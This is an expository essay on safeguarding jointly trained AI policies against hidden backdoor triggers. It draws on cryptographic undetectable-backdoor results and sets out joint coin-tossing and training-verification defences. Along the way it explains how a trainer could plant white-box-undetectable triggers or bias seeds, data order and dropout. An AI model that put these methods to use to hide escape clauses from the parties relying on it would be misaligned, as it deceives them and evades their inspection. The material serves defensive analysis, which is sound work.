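# Joint and verifiable training as a safeguard against hidden triggers in committed AI policies

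## Hidden escape clauses and where in training they can enter

A committed policy is a trained neural network that a party hands over, or binds itself to run, to make its future decisions. Two parties may want one when both would gain from cooperating but neither can trust the other's promises. If the network is fixed and both parties know what it does, neither has to guess at the other's intentions. An escape clause is a hidden behaviour in the network that releases its maker from the commitment when a secret trigger appears. The trigger is either a special input or a small change to an ordinary one. The research literature mostly calls such a behaviour a backdoor. Since 2022 cryptographers have proved that some kinds of network can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even when the tester has all of the network's parameters. A party that cannot find an escape clause after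 training might still be able to prevent one by sharing control of the training or checking how it is done.

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, each run a reservoir on the same river. In a dry month, both do better if both release water on an agreed schedule, but each has a reason to hold back. They decide to jointly train a network, P, to read both agents' daily reports and order the releases at both dams. B wants P to apply the agreed rule whoever benefits. A wants this on most days, but also wants a secret exception. Whenever A chose to alter the last digits of one reading in its report, P would order B to release water and let A keep its own. On every other day P would follow the rule, and B's tests would find nothing.

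### Two agents building a third

The idea that AIs might commit themselves by building something together predates today's networks. In *trade or merge?*, a 2008 message to a mailing list on advanced AI, Wei Dai compared two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of those costs but adds agency costs, since the owners must watch the managers for as long as the company exists. Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without agency costs by creating a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their utility functions (the numerical scores by which each ranks outcomes) and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. Each would need to check the new AI once, during its construction, which Dai thought much easier than establishing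 what code an existing AI is running.

Tim Freeman proposed a way for an agent to prove to another which source code it runs. The two agents jointly monitor the building of a successor that runs the code in question, and the first agent then shuts down and gives the successor its resources. In Dai's version, the other agent also shuts down and hands over its resources, so the successor acts for both, on code that both have accepted. He called this secure joint construction.

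But whichever side hands over its resources first is exposed. Dai proposed writing the failure cases into the new agent. If only one side ever transfers its resources, the new agent acts exactly as that side would have. It carries out the cooperative plan only when both have transferred, so neither side loses by going ahead. In the river case, P would run A's dam in A's interest until it also controlled B's dam.

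Dai also sketched the arrangement as a game. Each player sends a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for each distinct program it receives. Each player then decides whether to transfer its resources to the machine, which from then on makes that player's moves. When the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, one equilibrium is for both players to send the same program and transfer their resources, provided that the program cooperates when everyone has done so and defects otherwise. Others in the same discussion worked out that such a device can enforce any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone.

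All of this assumes that two parties who distrust each other can watch a machine being built and be sure of what it is. Dai acknowledged that he was simply assuming the necessary technology would exist. A later forum post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, still treats merging as a likely way for AIs to coordinate more easily than people can. It adds that an AI that allows humans to shut it down or change it seemingly could not merge with one that does not. Such a human override is also a way out of the commitment, but the other side knows about it and can weigh it before agreeing, which is impossible with a hidden exit.

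### From readable code to trained weights

A neural network is a long formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the weights. Training begins with random weights. The trainer's program runs the network on a batch of examples from the data, measures the error, shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. The code, the architecture, the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each shift) and the sequence of stages together make up the training recipe. The random choices along the way are the coins: the starting weights, the order of the data, the units that the program switches off for a moment in the technique called dropout, and any sampling. A program usually computes all the coins from one short random string, the seed. In symbols,

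*w* = *T*(*R*, *D*, *r*),

where *R* is the recipe, *D* the data, *r* the coins, *T* the whole computation and *w* the final weights. Once the parties fix *R*, *D* and *r*, and every machine does its arithmetic in the same way, only one *w* can come out.

Dai's scheme suits an agent made of readable code. A and B study the program text beforehand, and during construction they compare what goes into the machine with that text. Ordinary software relies on the same kind of link between the text and what runs. Copyleft licences, for example, oblige anyone who distributes a program to make its source code available. Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that these licences are valuable only because people can audit and reproduce the relation between source code and the compiled program. In Hatta's view, this link breaks for large language models, because rebuilding one takes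 its code, data, weights, hyperparameters, toolchain and hardware configuration together.

P is in the same position. It has a recipe that A and B can read, but nobody wrote its weights, and nobody can read the water-sharing rule from them. Suppose A brings a finished *w* and both agents watch a machine load it. B then knows that the machine runs *w*, but knows almost nothing about what *w* will do in a dry month when a reading ends in certain digits. Freeman's safeguard consisted entirely of joint monitoring of the assembly, which comes too late here because *w* has already been trained. For joint construction to work for trained networks, B has to watch the training or obtain evidence about it that A cannot fake.

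That conclusion would be premature if B could examine *w* thoroughly enough. Whether B can depends on what an examination can detect, and this has exact definitions.

### Black-box and white-box undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) supplied the definitions that later work uses. In its example, a bank orders a loan classifier from an outside provider. The provider plants a backdoor, then sells loan applicants a service that tells each one how to change a few insignificant digits of the application so that the bank approves it. The river case has the same structure, with B in place of the bank and A in place of the applicant, since a decision to release or to hold is also a classification.

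The definitions compare an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one. The honest algorithm, given data, returns a network *h*. The dishonest algorithm returns a network *h̃* and a secret key. A further procedure, the activation, takes any input *x* together with the key and returns an input *x′* close to *x* on which *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The planting is undetectable if no efficient test can tell *h̃* from *h*. More exactly, let a test output 1 when it judges a network suspect. Its advantage is

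| Pr[test(*h̃*) = 1] − Pr[test(*h*) = 1] |,

and for every test that runs in polynomial time this advantage must be negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the size of the problem grows.

The difference between the two grades of undetectability is in what the test may look at:

- **Black-box:** the test may only submit inputs to the network and observe the outputs. A party that rents access to P over a network connection is in this position.
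- **White-box:** the test receives the complete description, with architecture and all the weights. A party that has P on its own disk is in this position, and in a joint construction that ought to include B.

White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee for the planter, and so is worse for B. It implies that the planted network is as accurate as an honestly trained one, because otherwise an accuracy test would separate them, and that triggered inputs almost never appear in ordinary data. B therefore can't use held-out examples to detect the trigger, however many B has.

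An honestly trained network also has weak points called adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network gets wrong after a tiny change. For inputs with *d* dimensions, geometry more or less guarantees that a change of size about √*d* is enough. A could look for such weak points in an honestly trained P, but B could look for them with the same tools and could insist on a training method that makes them rarer. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a planted trigger works even if the honest method produces no adversarial examples at all, that it needs a far smaller change to the input (about *d*^ε for a small ε), and that using it requires a key that only the planter holds.

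### Changing the model, or only the coins

To plant an escape clause using the signature construction, the simpler of the two that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, A has to change the model itself. A digital signature scheme gives its owner a secret key for signing messages and a public key with which anyone can check the signatures. A attaches a signature checker to a finished classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, so they get the classifier's normal answer. When an input does contain one, the checker sets the answer instead.

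This construction works for any classifier and any training method. It requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on the same assumption. Even with the weights, B cannot find a single input on which the altered network behaves differently from the original, because B would have to forge a signature to find one. The construction is also non-replicable, meaning that B could watch A use the escape clause many times and still be unable to produce a new trigger.

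B may be able to recognise from the weights that the network contains a signature checker. The construction does not disguise the checker, so the proof establishes only black-box undetectability. A might still disguise it well. Some signature schemes have checks that fit into a network only four layers deep, so adding a checker need not make a deeper network any deeper. But no honest run of an agreed recipe would produce a checker. A must put it in by hand or write it into the recipe, and a check that ties P's weights to the agreed training would expose the difference.

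The random-features construction requires much less of A, and it is the more troubling one for joint training. It concerns a learning method in which the first layer of the network consists of random weights that nobody trains. For random Fourier features the classifier has the form

*h*(*x*) = sign( Σᵢ *wᵢ* · cos(2π(⟨*gᵢ*, *x*⟩ + *bᵢ*)) ),

in which the vectors *gᵢ* come from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the *bᵢ* are random offsets, and training sets only the output weights *wᵢ*. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed data and follows the prescribed algorithm throughout, and departs from honesty only in drawing the *gᵢ*. They come from a different distribution, which looks Gaussian to every efficient test but contains a secret direction. When A shifts an input along that direction, every cosine changes sign, and the answer changes sign with them.

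The proof that B can't detect the planted features rests on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. A solver receives pairs (*y*, *z*), in which *y* is a Gaussian vector, and must tell whether the *z* values are uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1 or were computed as γ⟨*y*, *s*⟩ plus a little noise, taken modulo 1, for a fixed secret vector *s*. A test that detected the planted features would solve this problem, which earlier work had shown to be as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Much of post-quantum cryptography rests on that lattice problem. The same paper gives a second version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. In that version, the difficulty of detection rests on sparse principal component analysis,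 the problem of spotting a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of noisy data, and ultimately on the planted clique conjecture, which says that a hidden dense cluster in a random graph is hard to find.

White-box undetectability holds here in full, and B cannot detect the escape clause even if A hands over the training data and the random bits used in training along with the weights. If B had dictated the data and the algorithm and demanded a cryptographic proof that A ran exactly that algorithm on exactly that data, A could supply a valid proof and P could still contain the escape clause. The proof is useful only if the random bits are also secured. Goldwasser and colleagues give three ways to do this: the verifier supplies the bits, the trainer proves that it sampled them properly, or several servers generate them jointly.

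The random-features version hides its machinery, but its activation adds the same key to every input. Anyone who obtains a single report both before and after the change can therefore subtract one from the other to find the key and use the exit too. In the river case, B has its own gauges. If B suspects one of A's reports and knows the true figures, it could work out the key from a single use. The signature construction does not have this weakness, but it does not hide its machinery.

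Both white-box proofs also cover only networks with one hidden layer, whose random weights stay as the trainer drew them. Ordinary deep learning starts from random weights in every layer and then changes all of them by gradient descent, the repeated small shifts described above. The 2022 paper describes its result as a proof of concept and leaves open whether a pattern planted in the starting weights would survive this training.

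B could try to disable the escape clause without finding it. A little extra training on B's own machines may not work, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove that whoever plants the clause can convert any network into one of similar size, one layer deeper, that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged, whatever B trains it to do. B could instead add random noise to every input and average P's answers, which protects against changes smaller than the noise. But if B announced that it would add one per cent noise to all readings, A would prepare a trigger that changes them by three per cent, and the more noise B adds to stop that, the worse P's decisions become on honest reports.

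### Deeper networks and language models

Work since 2022 has widened the class of models in two directions, and in each case it matters what the trainer has to control.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, removed the restriction on the training method. Their backdoors are white-box undetectable and non-replicable, and they work with any training procedure, provided the honest trainer also finishes by obfuscating the network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but nobody can understand its code. Companies might want it to protect trade secrets or private training data. The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong form in which no efficient test can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equivalent programs of the same size. Kalavasis and colleagues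 also extend the idea to language models. Text has no insignificant digits in which to hide a trigger, so they use steganography, which hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and assume that a suitable steganographic function exists.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes its constructions as purely theoretical. It adds that the known obfuscation methods are far too inefficient to use, and that even the honest networks in this setting must contain obfuscated circuits, which makes them rather artificial. A faces a more basic difficulty with the scheme, because B has to accept an obfuscated P. Two agents who build a policy together have no trade secret in it to protect from each other, so B would be wise to remove any obfuscation step from the recipe.

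The paper by Bogdanov and colleagues goes back to the coins and brings them into deep networks. The networks must satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer is a frozen random Gaussian matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number *m*.
- The remaining layers, however many, are bi-Lipschitz: a small change going in cannot produce a very large change coming out, nor the other way round. Within that limit the trainer may train them freely.
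- The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel intensities.

Any efficient training algorithm that satisfies these constraints has a backdoored version that differs only in how it generates the randomness for the first layer. This version chooses the first-layer matrix together with a secret vector **z** that the matrix maps almost to zero, so the network gives nearly the same output for any input *x* and for *x* + **z**. Without **z**, finding any pair of inputs whose outputs are this close is as hard as standard lattice problems. In a small demonstration on pictures of clothing, the network mapped an image of an ankle boot and its altered copy much closer together than images of two different ankle boots.

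Unlike the escape clause that flips a decision, this one lets A make P give almost the same output to two reports that should get different ones, but only if the reports differ along one secret direction. That would be useful to A if, for example, P should tighten the schedule when the figures change and A does not want it to.

The hiding is statistical, so even an examiner with unlimited computing power learns little from the weights. The honest and planted distributions still differ by an amount of the order of √(*m*/*n*), and Bogdanov and colleagues give an efficient test that achieves about that advantage. With 10,000 inputs compressed to 100, the square root is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the leading term in the planter's advantage over everyone else is 2^(*n*/*m*), or 2^100. B receives only one network, so the test tells B almost nothing, but a buyer of hundreds of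 networks from the same dishonest maker might gather enough evidence to detect the planting.

The same authors criticize the older random-Fourier-features construction. They measure a backdoor's strength as the ratio of what the key holder can do to what the best efficient outsider can do. The older construction scores below one, which means someone without the key can do better than its owner. This makes it weaker as a private escape clause, but B would still have a policy that anyone can manipulate.

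Their theorem implies that honest networks that meet the three constraints also contain colliding pairs, though nobody can find them. An honest P and a planted P may therefore have exactly the same weights, differing only in that A knows a **z** for the planted one. No examination of the weights can settle what A learned while making them, so B should look at the history of the run, which can.

For language models, the position in October 2026 is less clear-cut than the theorems for smaller networks might suggest. Besides the obfuscation result, Draguns and colleagues (2024) write a cryptographic trigger condition directly into a model's weights. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention two constructions from 2026 for practical image classifiers. One relies on sparse principal component analysis to hide its change in a pre-trained network, and the other relies on experiments to support its claim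 to resist defences. None of these results proves that a trigger can be hidden from white-box inspection in a language model trained end to end in the usual way and handed over without obfuscation. This gap should give B little comfort. Although no theorem rules out a successful inspection of such a model, B would still need an inspection method that works, and some reason to believe that it works when A has had every opportunity to study it first.

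### The points of entry

We can use the formula *w* = *T*(*R*, *D*, *r*) to list every place where A could interfere. If the P that runs at the dams differs from the P that honest training would have produced, then A must have influenced the recipe, the data or the coins, or somebody computed *T* wrongly, or the weights changed after the run, or the machine at the dam is running something else.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a similar list from the attacker's side, of the channels through which information about a trigger condition can reach a model. They are the labels of poisoned examples, training inputs tuned to the trigger, the randomness of training, direct edits to the weights, a secret supplied when the model runs, and an outside service that the model consults. The last two are outside the network, so A and B also need to agree on which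 inputs and connections P will have once it is in charge. Kaneko proves that poisoned labels alone cannot give a trigger the kind of cryptographic protection that training randomness and direct edits to the weights can.

The recipe deserves suspicion even though A and B can both read it, because B may learn little from reading it if only A has the expertise to design it. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as the more serious limit on checking a trainer's work by cryptographic proof. Such a proof helps when the trainer supplies only computing power, but helps far less when the trainer also supplies the expertise. An obfuscation step proposed "for privacy" is an obvious warning sign, but B would find it harder to refuse an unusual component with a plausible engineering excuse.

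Several techniques could establish that the training run itself was carried out honestly. In secure multiparty computation (MPC), the parties train together without seeing each other's inputs. Alternatively, A trains alone and keeps a training log of saved weights, data order and settings, which B uses to re-run a sample of the steps. In exact replay, both parties run the whole training and compare the results bit for bit. If the results differ, a referee with little computing power determines which party is wrong by checking one small step. A proof of training is a short cryptographic proof that given weights result from a given recipe, data and seed.

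None of these can replace the others. If A chose the seed to produce an escape clause, an exact replay reproduces the clause and a proof of training certifies it. If both parties generated the randomness fairly but nobody checked the run, A can ignore that randomness, or train honestly and attach a signature checker at the end. A needs only one of the openings in the following table, so B must close them all.

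| Entry point | What A could do there | Safeguard aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Draw the starting weights or other random choices from a rigged distribution | Jointly generated randomness, so that both parties contribute to the seed and neither can steer it |
| Data | Add or alter examples so that P learns to respond to a trigger | A data set that both parties agree on, with a cryptographic commitment: a published value that fixes the set before training starts |
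| Recipe and code | Propose a stage, component or line of code that serves the exit | A recipe that both parties can read and that they fix in advance, without obfuscation |
| Arithmetic during the run | Compute some steps differently from what the recipe prescribes | Secure multiparty training, spot checks on a training log, exact replay with a referee, or a proof of training |
| Edits after the run | Change the weights between the last training step and the handover | The same checks on the run, provided that they end at the very weights B receives |
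| Substitution at deployment | Run a different network in P's place | Attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which program it ran on which data |

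## Jointly generated randomness

The random-features construction needs only control of the coins, so B has to get coins that A could not have rigged. Goldwasser and colleagues give three options, the first of which is for the verifier to supply the coins. They were thinking of a client that pays for training and has only the trainer to worry about. A bank, for example, gains nothing by putting a backdoor in its own loan classifier. This option fails in the river case because both sides have a reason to cheat. B owns a dam, and if it supplied the coins, it could plant an escape clause of its own.

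The second option, a proof from the trainer that it sampled the coins correctly, is harder than it sounds, because nobody can tell from a number how it was drawn. A can prove that it computed all its coins from a certain seed, but it could have tried a million seeds first and kept the one it liked best. A can prove honest sampling only if something outside its control entered the draw after A had fixed its own part. That makes the draw a joint coin toss, which is the third option. This option requires several servers, at least one of them honest, but A and B can be the servers, so B doesn't have to trust an outsider.

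### Tossing a coin at a distance

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, posed the problem for a divorced couple who live in different cities and want to decide who gets the car. If Bob calls heads and Alice then flips a coin at her end and tells him it was tails, he has no reason to believe her. Blum's solution is for one of them to fix a secret before the other one speaks. Laur (2008), in *A Crash Course to Coin Flipping*, gives the form that is now usual. For a seed of *k* bits it goes as follows:

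1. A picks a random string *r*_A of *k* bits and sends B a cryptographic commitment to it.
2. B picks a random string *r*_B of *k* bits and sends it openly.
3. A opens the commitment by revealing *r*_A, and B checks that it matches.
4. Both compute the seed *s* = *r*_A ⊕ *r*_B. The operation ⊕, called XOR, compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree.

With four bits, if A committed to 1011 and B sent 0110, the seed is 1101.

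The commitment has to be hiding, so that B learns nothing about *r*_A from it, and binding, so that A cannot open it to any other string. Suppose that B is honest and A is not. Because the commitment is binding, A had already settled *r*_A when B drew *r*_B. For any seed *t* that A might want, exactly one value of *r*_B produces it, namely *t* ⊕ *r*_A, and B draws that value with probability 2^−*k*. Every seed is equally likely, whatever A committed to. Now suppose that A is honest and B is not. B can choose *r*_B in any way it likes, but because the commitment is hiding, the choice can't depend on *r*_A. Again exactly one value of *r*_A leads to *t*, and A drew it with probability 2^−*k*. So one honest party is enough to make the seed uniform, and that party doesn't need to know whether the other is honest. (Many commitments hide the value only from parties with limited computing power.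 In that case the seed is uniform as far as any efficient test can tell.)

The order of the messages matters because, if A sent *r*_A openly in the first step, B could reply with *r*_A ⊕ *t* and make the seed any value *t* it wanted.

In Blum's protocol, Bob publishes a number *n* that is the product of two large primes, both of which leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Alice commits to a number *x* by sending him the remainder of *x*² on division by *n*. Half of this square's roots have a Jacobi symbol (a sign that is quick to compute) of +1 and half have −1. Bob guesses the sign of Alice's root, which he can't do better than blindly, and she then reveals *x*. Alice can't switch to a root with the other sign, because knowing two roots with opposite signs would let her factor *n*. Later versions don't need factoring to be hard. Any one-way function is enough for Blum's protocol, according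 to Moran, Naor and Segev (2015) in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*.

The parties can also generate the few hundred bits that a seed needs. Blum's exchange flips 80 coins at a time, and *Parallel Coin-Tossing and Constant-Round* gives a protocol that tosses as many coins as the parties need in a fixed number of rounds and meets the standard that general methods for secure computation require.

### From one seed to every coin

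A large training run uses far more random numbers than two parties could toss one by one, so a program has to stretch the seed with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a short string into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, list the places where training uses such numbers. Nearly all of them start from the same raw material, whole numbers spread evenly over a range such as 0 to 2^64, which the program then converts:

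| Where training uses chance | How the program gets it from the seed |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | It turns two even random numbers *u*₀ and *u*₁ between 0 and 1 into one bell-curve number, √(−2 ln *u*₀) · cos(2π*u*₁), and scales it to the size of the layer |
| Data order | It shuffles the agreed list of examples, with a new shuffle for each pass through the data |
| Dropout | It draws a number for each unit at each step and switches the unit off if the number falls below the dropout rate |
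| Data augmentation | It draws the position of a crop, the strength of a blur or the change in colour |
| Reinforcement-learning samples | It draws a number between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick an action or a word from the probabilities that the model assigns |

A separate sub-seed for each row is convenient because a change to one part of the program then doesn't affect the other random streams. The dropout sub-seed, for example, can be a hash of the seed together with the word "dropout". Some generators, such as Philox, can also compute the number at any position directly, so B can check the dropout choices at step 40,000 without first generating all the earlier ones.

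Reinforcement learning needs more care because the model learns from its own outputs. The seed fixes the random number behind each choice, but the choice also depends on the model's current weights, so B can check a sample only if it has those weights. If P practises on a simulated river, the simulated rainfall must come from the seed too. Live web search results and human ratings can't be generated from a seed, so the parties have to record them as data.

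B has reason to insist on joint coins for all the randomness in training, not only for the starting weights, where the proven constructions hide their secrets. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, found that an attacker who controls only the order of genuine training data can degrade a model or give it a backdoor. Yuan, Oprea and Tan (2023), in *Dropout Attacks*, found that an attacker who controls only the dropout choices can ruin a model's performance on a chosen class while its overall accuracy stays within the normal range.

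Ordinary software isn't ready for this use. Prabhu and colleagues found that machine-learning frameworks have no common policy for setting seeds, and that some set them from a fixed string or the system clock. The generators differ between frameworks, and sometimes between types of hardware within one framework. Two machines given the same seed may therefore produce different coins, unless the recipe also names the generator and how the program converts its output. Prabhu and colleagues also built RNGGuard, a tool that searches a library's source code for random functions and replaces insecure calls with secure ones while the program runs. They tested it on PyTorch, a widely used framework, where the basic version slowed the work moderately. Such a tool would help an honest trainer find calls that take their randomness from somewhere other than the seed. It wouldn't stop A from switching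 it off on a machine that A controls, so B still needs to check the run itself. Exact replay also has to remove rounding differences between processors, which are another source of randomness.

Once A and B agree on a seed, B can recompute any coin and compare it with the one that A used, which is much better than running statistical tests on A's coins. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) shows how weak such tests can be. It describes two successful attacks on randomised smoothing, a method that averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an input. The first replaced the bell-curve noise with noise of another shape, which a test could detect. The second flipped selected bits in the random numbers, and was very hard to detect with the standard test suite of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at its default settings. The attacks concern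 a model in use, not its training, but B would use the same tests to check A's coins.

The choice of generator also matters. No efficient test can distinguish the output of a cryptographically secure generator from true randomness. If a harmful pattern that A can describe in advance and a program can check for appeared noticeably more often in the generator's output than in truly random coin flips, checking for it would be such a test. So with a secure generator and a fair seed, A is not noticeably more likely to get such a pattern than with truly random coin flips. The popular Mersenne Twister doesn't have this guarantee. Prabhu and colleagues consider cryptographic generators too slow for machine learning in general, but A and B could use one just for the starting weights and the data order, which need far fewer random numbers than dropout does over a long run.

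### Public beacons

A and B could also take the seed from a public beacon, a service that publishes fresh random numbers at regular intervals. NIST runs one that releases 512 bits every minute. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025), a paper on checking that a training method protects private data, discusses an earlier proposal to use this beacon for the random choices in the checking protocol. For the river policy, A and B could sign an agreement on Monday that the seed will be the number published at noon on Wednesday. Both would learn it at the same moment, and neither could stop its publication.

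They must name the minute in advance. If A could choose the minute afterwards, it would have 1,000 seeds to pick from in less than 17 hours.

Whoever runs the beacon, or breaks into it, may know the number early or choose it. The 2025 paper mentions the usual answer of XORing the outputs of several beacons, so that the result is random if at least one source is. That holds only if the other sources can't react to the honest one. An operator who publishes last, after seeing the other numbers, can cancel them out and set the seed.

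B could try to protect itself from a dishonest operator by adding a string of its own. If B reveals the string before the beacon's number comes out, the operator can adjust the number in response. If B commits to the string beforehand and opens it afterwards, the operator can't do this, but B will know the seed before A does and can refuse to open. Two parties who trust the operator more than they trust each other should therefore use the beacon alone. If they trust nobody, they are left with Blum's protocol and its main weakness.

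With a beacon, A can also use the second option of Goldwasser and colleagues when it needs to keep its coins private, for example because the coins hide personal records in the data. A commits to a secret string, waits for the beacon, trains with the XOR of the two, and proves, without revealing the string, that it did so. Blum had already described using coin flipping this way, to give one party a random number that it could not choose and that the other party does not know.

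### When one side learns the seed first

After the second step of the coin toss, A holds both strings and can compute the seed, while B has only its own string. If A doesn't like the seed, it can withhold *r*_A, blame a broken connection and suggest starting again. Laur's theorem on the protocol explicitly assumes that nobody halts early.

Blum recognized in 1981 that Alice might stop partway through the protocol because she dislikes the result. The messages in his protocol are signed, so Bob can take them to a judge who enforces completion. Blum thought of this judge as a computer following fixed rules. But even a judge can't make Alice reveal a string that she claims to have lost in a disk failure.

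More elaborate protocols can reduce the advantage of the party that stops early, but they can't remove it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved this for every two-party protocol that tosses a single bit and requires the honest party to output something even if the other quits. At every point in the exchange, each party has a default, which is the bit it would output if the other party stopped then. Before the first message the two defaults are independent, so they agree about half the time, but by the end they must nearly always agree. Some messages must therefore make agreement more likely, and a cheater can exploit them. If the cheater's current default is the bit it wants, it sends one more message, which makes the other party's default more likely to match, and then quits. Otherwise it quits at once and leaves the other party with an older default.

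Cleve defined 4*r* + 1 cheating strategies of this kind for a protocol with *r* rounds and averaged their effects. If honest parties agree with probability at least ½ + ε, then at least one strategy shifts the honest party's bit away from even odds by at least

ε / (4*r* + 1).

When honest parties always agree, ε is ½ and the bound becomes 1/(8*r* + 2). In a ten-round protocol, some cheater can therefore get its preferred bit at least 51.2% of the time. The cheater needs only ordinary computing power, and the bound holds under any cryptographic assumption.

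Moran and colleagues came close to this limit with a protocol whose bias is at most 1/(4*r* − *c*) for a constant *c*. The protocol hides one special round among the others. A party gains nothing by stopping before that round, when the messages carry no information about the result, or after it, when the result is already settled. A more general version of their theorem covers whole strings and gives an error of about 1/(2*r*) for a long seed that both parties receive. With 1,000 rounds, A could therefore raise the chance of any outcome it wants by at most about 0.05 percentage points. They leave open the problem of finding a version efficient enough for practical use.

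Moran and colleagues note that completely fair protocols exist for larger groups if most members are honest and every member can broadcast to all the others. In *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, Beimel, Omri and Orlov restate Cleve's result that a bias of order 1/*r* is unavoidable once half or more of the members can be malicious. This includes every two-party case in which one party may cheat.

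For a training seed, though, A's main advantage is the number of seeds it can reject, and there are simpler ways to limit that.

One remedy is a deposit that A forfeits if it fails to open its commitment. Suppose A wants a quirk that one seed in 1,000 produces, and values it at *V*. Rejecting a seed gives A one more draw, worth *V*/1000 on average, so any larger deposit makes rejection unprofitable. The rarer the quirk, the smaller the deposit needs to be. However, somebody has to hold the money, and an honest A would lose it if an outsider cut the connection when A was due to open its commitment.

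Another option after a failed opening is to continue without A's share. Cleve describes a protocol that tosses many coins and takes the majority, in which the honest party substitutes its own random bits if the other stops. If A and B copied this directly, B could choose the replacement for *r*_A and so control the whole seed. The replacement should instead come from a source outside both parties, such as a beacon number published after the deadline. By refusing to open, A would then get one extra draw that it couldn't see in advance, which raises the chance of a one-in-1,000 quirk to just under one in 500. Both parties also need to post their messages where others can see them, so that B can't pretend the opening never arrived.

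The strictest rule is to allow no restarts. If the toss fails, the parties don't build P, so A can't reject a seed without losing the deal. The rule has to cover every excuse for a new seed, including a bug that A discovers in the recipe. After a genuine crash during training, the parties can resume from the last checkpoint with the same seed.

A short deadline helps with all three. If A must open its commitment within a minute of receiving *r*_B, it has no time to train P and check the result. It can judge the seed only by properties it can compute quickly, such as features of the starting weights or perhaps the behaviour of a very small trial model. A party that can abandon a run halfway is more dangerous, since it has had weeks to test the half-trained policy, but each attempt then uses up a large part of a training run.

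### What 1,000 restarts are worth

If none of these rules is in force and A can force 1,000 restarts, A can choose among 1,000 seeds. This gives A about as much control as setting 10 bits of the seed directly (log₂ 1000 ≈ 10). Whether this is dangerous depends on what A wants.

Suppose first that A wants a quirk that appears by chance in one run out of 1,000. Perhaps P reads a certain rare combination of gauge values in A's favour. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 seeds produces it is

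1 − (1 − 1/1000)^1000 ≈ 0.63.

If A can recognise a good seed, it has a 63% chance of getting what it wants, compared with 0.1% from a single fair seed.

Now suppose that A wants the planted pattern from the random-features construction. P has 1,000 random cosine features, and A has picked a secret change to its reports that should reverse the sign of every one. Say that a feature fits if the change moves its cosine by half a turn, give or take a twentieth of a turn. If A fixed the change before the draw, each honestly drawn feature fits with a probability of about 0.1. All 1,000 fit with probability 10^−1000, and 1,000 restarts raise this only to 10^−997. A would need about 3,300 bits of choice to get the pattern, but the restarts provide only 10.

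Settling for a partial fit doesn't help A much. On average 100 features fit, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, and the best of 1,000 draws will have about 130. To reverse even half the features, A would need a draw about 42 standard deviations above the average. Restarts only let A choose among patterns that arise by chance, so they can't reproduce one that has to be constructed deliberately.

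The calculation changes if A picks the direction after the draw. The figure of 0.1 per feature assumed that the direction and the features were independent, but A can now fit the direction to the features. To shift every cosine by exactly half a turn, A needs a change Δ with ⟨*gᵢ*, Δ⟩ = ½ for every feature *gᵢ*. With 1,000 features, this is a system of 1,000 linear equations. If a report contains at least 1,000 numbers, a solution almost certainly exists and a computer can find it quickly. With 2,000 numbers in a report, the smallest solution has a length of about 0.5, compared with about 45 for a report whose entries are typically around 1. A needs no restarts, and the features are generated honestly. This fits the criticism by Bogdanov and colleagues that an outsider can do better against this kind of network than the holder of the planted key.

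If there are more features than inputs, the equations generally have no exact solution. A can still look for a change that shifts the phase of each cosine by roughly a half turn plus a whole number of turns, but this requires a search among lattice points, which nobody knows how to do efficiently in many dimensions.

Either way, A has no secret, because B knows the same features and can solve the same equations to find the same weak point, which is an ordinary adversarial example. Fair coins therefore prevent A from having a trigger that only A knows, but they don't remove the weaknesses P would have had anyway.

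### Why the seed comes last

If A knows the seed before the data and the recipe are final, it doesn't need to force any restarts. Suppose the data set has ten optional documents. A can then make 2^10 = 1,024 versions of the data, each leading to a different P, so it again has ten bits of choice. This time B sees nothing suspicious, because A can try the versions in private. Ten harmless-looking settings with two reasonable values each would work just as well. Twenty would give A about a million versions, though it could try only as many as its computing power allows.

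The seed determines a shuffle, which is a rule for rearranging whatever list of data the program receives. If the parties fix the list before they generate the seed, the shuffle puts it in a random order, however A arranged it. But if A can still rearrange the list after seeing the shuffle, it can undo the shuffle and get any order it likes. Similarly, a party that knows the random features before the parties decide on the reports' units and encodings could propose a format that suits the change it wants to make.

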